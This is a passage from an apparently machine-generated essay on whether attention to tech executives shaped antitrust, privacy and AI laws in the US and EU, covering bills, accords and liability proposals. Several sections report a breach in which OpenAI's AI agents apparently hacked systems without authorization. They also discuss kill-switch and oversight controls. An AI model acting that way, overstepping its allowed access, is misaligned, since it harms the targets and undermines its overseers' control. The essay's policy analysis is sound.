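| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Illegal monopolies, but Google keeps its advertising exchange | Justice Department said in September it was weighing next steps |
| Amazon | September 2023 | No trial yet | Trial due in late March 2027, date in dispute |
| Apple | March 2024 | No trial yet | Trial to come |

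The Meta case shows that a chief executive's words can matter little under a law about markets. The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp under a "buy-or-bury" strategy, and its complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that it was better to buy than to compete. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC because Meta did not hold a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Law360 observed that the outcome exposed a difficulty with using slow litigation against fast-changing markets. Insurance Journal (2025) called it Big Tech's first decisive win since the crackdown began in Trump's first term. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the FTC was pressing an appeals court to revive the case.

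Google has twice lost on the facts without having to give up a business. In the search case, the judge ordered it to share data with competitors and barred certain exclusive agreements, but let it keep Chrome. The government is asking an appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and other companies, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for oral arguments as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

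In the advertising case, the Justice Department's argument was partly about Google's character. Its lawyers said that Google's past behavior showed it could not be trusted to run AdX, the exchange where publishers sell advertising space and pay a 20% fee. On September 2, 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale and chose rules on Google's conduct instead. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". The Straits Times' *Google escapes ad tech breakup in third Big Tech antitrust loss* (2026) noted that this was the third failed attempt in a row to break up a technology giant.

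Investors have not treated these rulings as punishment. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained about $1.3 trillion in market value in the year after the search remedy, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), though enthusiasm for AI explains much of that. The Standard Oil case of 1911, by contrast, ended in a break-up, though that did not necessarily reduce Rockefeller's fortune.

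Two trials remain. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere by burying their products in its search results, according to The Standard's *Antitrust cases against US tech giants*. Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to keep the March trial date, because another trial against Amazon in California may start late (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). The Justice Department accuses Apple of illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly.

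Europe's Digital Markets Act was partly a response to the same problem. Because it sets rules in advance for companies above a certain size, the Commission doesn't have to define a market and prove a monopoly in each case. In April 2025, less than three years after the Act became law, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under it.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Episode | Chief executive in the spotlight | Proposal when attention peaked | Outcome |
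|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2013–2016 | None | Bill already in the Parliament | Strong law |
| California privacy, 2018 | Zuckerberg | Ballot measure collecting signatures | Law in about three months |
| Congress and privacy, 2018 | Zuckerberg | Nothing near a vote | No law |
| DMA and DSA, 2018–2022 | Zuckerberg at first | None until 2020 | Two strong laws |
| Congress and competition, 2020–2022 | Four at once | Bills came a year later | Only higher merger fees |

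Culpepper attributes these differences to timing and institutions. The timing explanation fits most of the cases in the table. The Snowden leaks and the Cambridge Analytica scandal each led to a law where a proposal was already pending, and Congress had none pending in 2018 or July 2020. The DMA and DSA are exceptions, since both passed even though the Commission had no draft when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke.

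Differences between EU and US institutions probably explain that exception. In the EU, only the Commission can normally propose a law, and once it does, the Parliament and the national governments are expected to negotiate until they agree. In the US Senate, a contested bill usually has to overcome a filibuster and needs a leader willing to give it floor time. A delay between a scandal and a draft law therefore hurts the law's chances much more in Washington than in Brussels.

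California's ballot rules had a similar effect. They let one persistent citizen, Mactaggart, bypass the legislature. He was also rich, so this route is less open than it sounds. The rules also gave the companies a reason to accept a law they disliked, because the alternative was a law they couldn't amend. Without the ballot route, California's legislators might have done much the same as Congress.

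Lobbying was heavy in all five episodes, so it can't by itself explain why some ended differently, but it does explain what happens by default. Lobbyists had nearly gutted the GDPR before the leaks, and they got the law they wanted in Virginia, where few people were paying attention. They are most effective when they only need to prevent a vote, as in the Senate in 2022.

Party division explains less of the legislative failure than one might expect. The 2022 privacy bill won 53 of 55 votes in committee, the app store bill won 20 of 22, and administrations of both parties brought antitrust suits. The most damaging disputes were often within a party or between the states and Washington. The parties did object to different things about the companies, and questioning four famous men together may have made this worse by letting each member raise whatever he or she disliked most.

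Together, these explanations leave a modest role for framing. Having a chief executive in the spotlight was neither necessary nor sufficient for major regulation. The GDPR passed without one, and Zuckerberg's testimony and the 2020 hearing led to no major federal law. California passed a privacy law and Congress did not, although both had the same villain in the same months. Weaker public anger in the United States probably does not explain Congress's inaction, because the Facebook survey experiment affected Americans at least as much as Europeans.

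The comparison assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the framing was similar everywhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether European coverage of Cambridge Analytica focused more on the business model or on American corporate power, while American coverage focused more on Zuckerberg. If so, structural framing could explain some of what the comparison attributes to timing and institutions. The five episodes are also not independent tests, because they influenced one another, as when California's law got in the way of a federal one.

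Personal attention had some effects that the other explanations don't account for well. Facebook stopped paying to defeat Mactaggart's measure in the week Zuckerberg was apologizing to Congress, which removed one opponent at a useful moment, though other large companies kept fighting it. The FTC order would probably not have required Zuckerberg's signature if the public had blamed only the company. Both effects were limited to Facebook. The rules that now bind its competitors came from drafts by Reding, Mactaggart and Vestager's staff, and those drafts would have been much the same whoever ran Facebook.

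## Has attention to company heads shaped AI law so far?

Mark Zuckerberg went to the Senate in 2018 to apologize, whereas Sam Altman went in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to propose a licensing system. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run it. AI executives have been targets of regulation, but they have also advocated and opposed rules that would bind them, so attention to them could have affected the law in more ways than it did with Facebook.

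| Measure | What set it off | Executives in the debate | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing idea, 2023 | Success of ChatGPT | Altman proposed it | Companies that need a licence | No law |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, 2023 | Success of ChatGPT | Altman and the head of Mistral criticized drafts | Companies that supply models | Law |
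| California's S.B. 1047, 2024 | Researchers' warnings | Musk for it, OpenAI and Meta against | Developers of the costliest models | Governor vetoed it |
| California's S.B. 53, 2025 | The veto and an expert report | Hardly any | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | No incident | OpenAI's president funded a campaign against its sponsor | Large developers | Law, due to start in January 2027 |
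| GUARD Act, 2025–2026 | Harm to children | Hardly any | Chatbot companies | Passed a Senate committee |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Fears about jobs, energy and safety | First finding names nine business leaders | Builders of data centres | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Hardly any | Developers of advanced systems | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Hugging Face breach and later incidents | Sponsors attacked "oligarchs" | Companies and persons | Pending |
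| White House Accord, 2026 | A run of hacking incidents | Six leaders signed it | Nobody, legally | Voluntary |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026 | The same incidents | Altman declined to testify | Developers and operators of AI agents | Pending |

### Altman asks for a licence

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley led the subcommittee that heard Altman on May 16, 2023. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

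Altman described the danger in structural terms, saying his worst fear was that "the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. Critics replied that the licensing he proposed would mainly keep out OpenAI's smaller competitors.

Altman had the senators' attention when he supported licensing at a May 2023 hearing, but nobody had a bill ready. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework that called for an independent body to license advanced models, but it never became law. In May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous. He had dropped his support for licensing before Congress would have had time to act on it.

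### The state laws

No scandal preceded S.B. 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the final version would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

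Musk supported the bill, and Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that, after amendments, its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, much as chief executives must vouch for their companies' accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. This rule, aimed at individuals, gave the bill's opponents one of their most effective arguments. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The warning was misleading, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, but Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024.

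Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his bill along those lines as S.B. 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but no executive was at the centre of the debate.

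The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law by dropping the ban and cutting the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million.

A month earlier, a political fund called Leading the Future had picked the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Executives affected the politics of AI law as donors, which doesn't depend on whether the public blames them.

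### Europe's late changes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI executives were widely known. The draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and the European Parliament added some in 2023. That May, Sam Altman said OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it couldn't comply, but he took the remark back within days. *Time* then reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category.

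The most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had been arguing that the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. European politicians had risked little by restraining large American technology companies, but this time they had European companies to protect. Few voters could have named Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, so public attention can't explain his influence.

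Negotiators reached a compromise that December that requires all suppliers of general-purpose models to document them, and suppliers of the most powerful models to also test them and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, mainly citing competitiveness and technical standards that weren't ready.

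### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Brockman. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company instead of Altman, whom Hawley had held to account for the Hugging Face breach that summer.

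The two-page accord commits companies to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do, including a check that they do not hack systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to verify that those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

It creates no legal duties, though it says a law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

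The accord had no dates until the administration met the companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An independent committee is also a weaker check at Meta, where Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the board.

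The signing focused on individuals more than any other event in the table, but the accord's contents were entirely structural. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg used the occasion to stress the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord may help create that confidence before anyone has checked whether the controls work. That could reduce demand for a law, as the green-energy default reduced support for a carbon tax. At a Senate hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

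### Congress after the breach

Hawley chaired that hearing. He had invited Altman, who declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Three years earlier, Hawley had asked Altman for advice in person, and Altman had offered it.

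Hawley attacked the executives as a group. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports his complaint that they announce their product is out of control and add, "But we're not responsible for it." He also rejected their request for an exemption from antitrust law. His criticism did not visibly win over the other Republicans. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Democrats on the panel asked for mandatory standards.

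The breach set off several bills, most of them aimed at companies. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's House office, describes one introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, the bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that use $100 million of computing power, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

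The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in September, would direct a federal agency to publish security standards for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October, Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

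Hawley's GUARD Act, one of the bills that has gone furthest, has no connection to the breach. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to his Senate office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The people at the center of this story were victims. In the bank experiment, stories about victims did no better than other scandal stories, but that experiment tested readers, not senators with victims' parents in the room.

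The most personalized text is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a draft that Bernie Sanders's Senate office prepared in March 2026. It opens with a finding that names nine business leaders and gives the net worth of five, including Musk's $826.6 billion. Yet the rule would stop the construction and upgrading of all large AI data centres, whoever owns them, until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and energy.

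The draft also cites executives' statements to support regulation, quoting Musk's 2018 remark that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" and Altman's 2023 call for a global regulatory framework. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published later by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, similarly cites past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the ban as a way to hold them to those commitments. Executives' public warnings about AI are useful to legislators even if nobody is angry at the executives.

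### Models, companies or people

Legislators regulating AI have to choose whether the rules apply to models with certain properties, to particular uses such as hiring, to certain kinds of companies, or to people in certain positions.

S.B. 1047 was a model-based bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly by spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count, for instance, computing power used to generate training data or to rerun a failed attempt.

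Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than models. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, which would include five to ten American firms. Its duties could extend to everything those firms do. That matters for cases like the Hugging Face breach, which involved models in internal use. S.B. 53 combines the two approaches. It applies to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold, and it places the heaviest duties on those with high revenue.

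Company-based rules differ from a focus on company heads, though the two are easy to confuse because both single out a few famous firms. These rules would apply to OpenAI in the same way if Altman left tomorrow. They also give an executive who dislikes being singled out less to complain about, since every large competitor has the same duties.

Liability gives companies a reason to take care without specifying how. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying for harm encourages companies to test for risks before release. The AI LEAD Act, which Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue when one harms them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's Senate office. The libertarian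 magazine Reason objected in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that this and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

### Could an executive go to prison?

A criminal prosecution over a breach like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly fail at present. Prosecutors who use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing. Ohm said the reports on the breach would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

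Lawyers disagree about what the existing law allows. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on that law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim it had not known one was possible.

| Basis for liability | What a court would have to find | Whom it would reach |
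|---|---|---|
| Hacking law today | The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized | Probably nobody in the Hugging Face case |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | No reasonable safeguards, and the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Developers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage | Operators |
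| Ohm's strict liability proposal | An AI cyberattack caused death or serious injury | Developers and deployers |
| Food and drug law | The executive had the authority to prevent the violation | The executive |

The second and third rows describe the bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy as summarized in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said executives could face prison if their products did damage. But the summary refers to developers and operators, and a developer is normally a company. A prosecutor would probably have to show that an executive personally took part in the decision to omit safeguards.

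As worded, the prison terms in Sanders's superintelligence bill would cover engineers as well as executives, though Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence* described the people at risk as "the individuals in charge".

*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) makes the most direct argument for holding executives liable. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. He says the fear of personal liability led him to worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist and to make sure bad news reached him early. He thinks corporate fines do not have that effect because they are small compared with a company's value. He would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, but he leaves open whether the penalties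 should be civil or criminal.

Food and drug law, which covers supplements, holds executives responsible without proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250. However, Tsetis's industry is not an obvious model of safety, since American companies can sell supplements without government approval.

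In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) proposes the same remedy because he distrusts the government. He would prefer sensible regulation but doubts that Trump's appointees could provide it, so he wants prosecutors to use existing laws. His argument concerns who runs the agencies more than the character of any AI executive.

A purely structural account of the danger can also support personal liability. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race between teams building AI. With two teams, maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time. Adding a penalty L for the leader of a team whose AI causes a disaster, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely, raises each team's best safety level from 0.5 to 0.5 + L/(1 + L). A penalty of 0.25 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 30%, and a penalty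 of 1 removes it.

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its severity multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If courts convicted one guilty executive in ten, the punishment would have to be ten times as large as the benefit of winning to deter fully. The £81,620 fine on a British bank's technology chief is far smaller than that. No one could be punished after a catastrophe that left no courts, so liability could deter only by attaching to smaller incidents beforehand.

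### Extinction warnings and the race

Executives rarely describe the danger as a result of their own choices. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sanders's data-centre draft collects several conditional offers by executives to slow down. Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Musk said he would slow AI down if he could.

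Altman called for coordination among companies in 2023, but in 2025 he opposed strict rules at a hearing about the race with China. According to Gizmodo, Zuckerberg wrote that the way to make superintelligence safe is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." By that argument, limits on its spread would look dangerous.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, argues that the extinction warnings themselves weakened regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to a hypothetical catastrophe to make existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only people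 able to control the technology. Musk signed a March 2023 call for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful models, but Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed it abided by it.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events at the European Commission. Its 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to water down much of the AI Act.

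The sequence of events fits less well on inspection. The 2021 draft of the Act contained no duties for the most powerful models, and these were added in 2023, when the extinction warnings were at their height. The governments that tried to weaken those duties were protecting companies such as Mistral and talked about innovation. The Commission's formal proposal to delay other parts of the Act came more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. Some of the most prominent people giving the warnings, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also supported S.B. 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

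Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In three experiments with about 10,800 participants, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, so the warnings could still have crowded other matters off their agendas. An executive can also sincerely fear extinction while his company's lobbyists oppose a law meant to reduce the risk. But in Brussels, and probably in Washington, appeals to competition weakened AI rules more clearly than talk of extinction did.

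### Musk against OpenAI

The longest-running personal story about AI, Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI and Sam Altman, has had little visible effect on regulation. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it and Altman, claiming that they had abandoned the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The next month, a federal judge dismissed another suit, in which Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of xAI's former engineers to take the secrets (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*).

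Neither case asked a court whether OpenAI's models were safe. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, did more to address safety. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure its business on conditions that apply only to OpenAI, one of which was that a safety committee of its non-profit must have the power to halt the release of a model. Musk's suit drew attention to the restructuring, but the attorneys general already had the authority to intervene and were examining it themselves.

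### Threats and violence

Attention to named executives has also carried physical risks. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a threat. *Wired* reported that the threat came from a man who had been involved with the activist group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's extinction by AI and listed AI executives and investors.

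Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his family and asking people on all sides to tone down their rhetoric. Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development condemned the attack, while some of the industry's supporters blamed the campaigners' warnings for it. The attack does not seem to have led to any of the measures in the table or caused any to fail. It probably made critics more careful about naming people, though nobody has measured that.

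The accused man's reported document makes it harder to blame personalized framing alone. He appears to have combined a list of names with a fear of extinction, which is a fear of what the technology will do no matter who builds it. A campaigner who never mentions an executive could not stop someone else from combining the two.

### Why the cases cannot establish a cause

Ten of the eleven measures in the table are laws, bills or proposals for law, and three became law. The sponsors of three others, the two Sanders bills and the AI Agent Accountability Act, heavily criticized executives, and none of those has passed. But if attacks on executives made no difference, there would still be a 29% chance (35/120) that all three would be among the seven that have not become law. All three are also less than a year old, while S.B. 53 had a predecessor in the previous year and the EU's law took three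 years.

More cases of the same kind would not show whether attention to company heads shaped AI law. New York's law borrowed from California's, so the two are not independent. AI executives have been famous throughout the period, which leaves no time when they were unknown for comparison. The Hugging Face breach prompted both the attacks on Altman and the bills, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

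The record can still rule out some general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Legislatures can pass AI laws without casting anyone as a villain, as California, New York and the EU did. An executive's prominence does not guarantee a law, since Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was not enacted. Attacks on rich individuals need not produce rules aimed at individuals. Sanders's data-centre bill, for example, would bind every builder.
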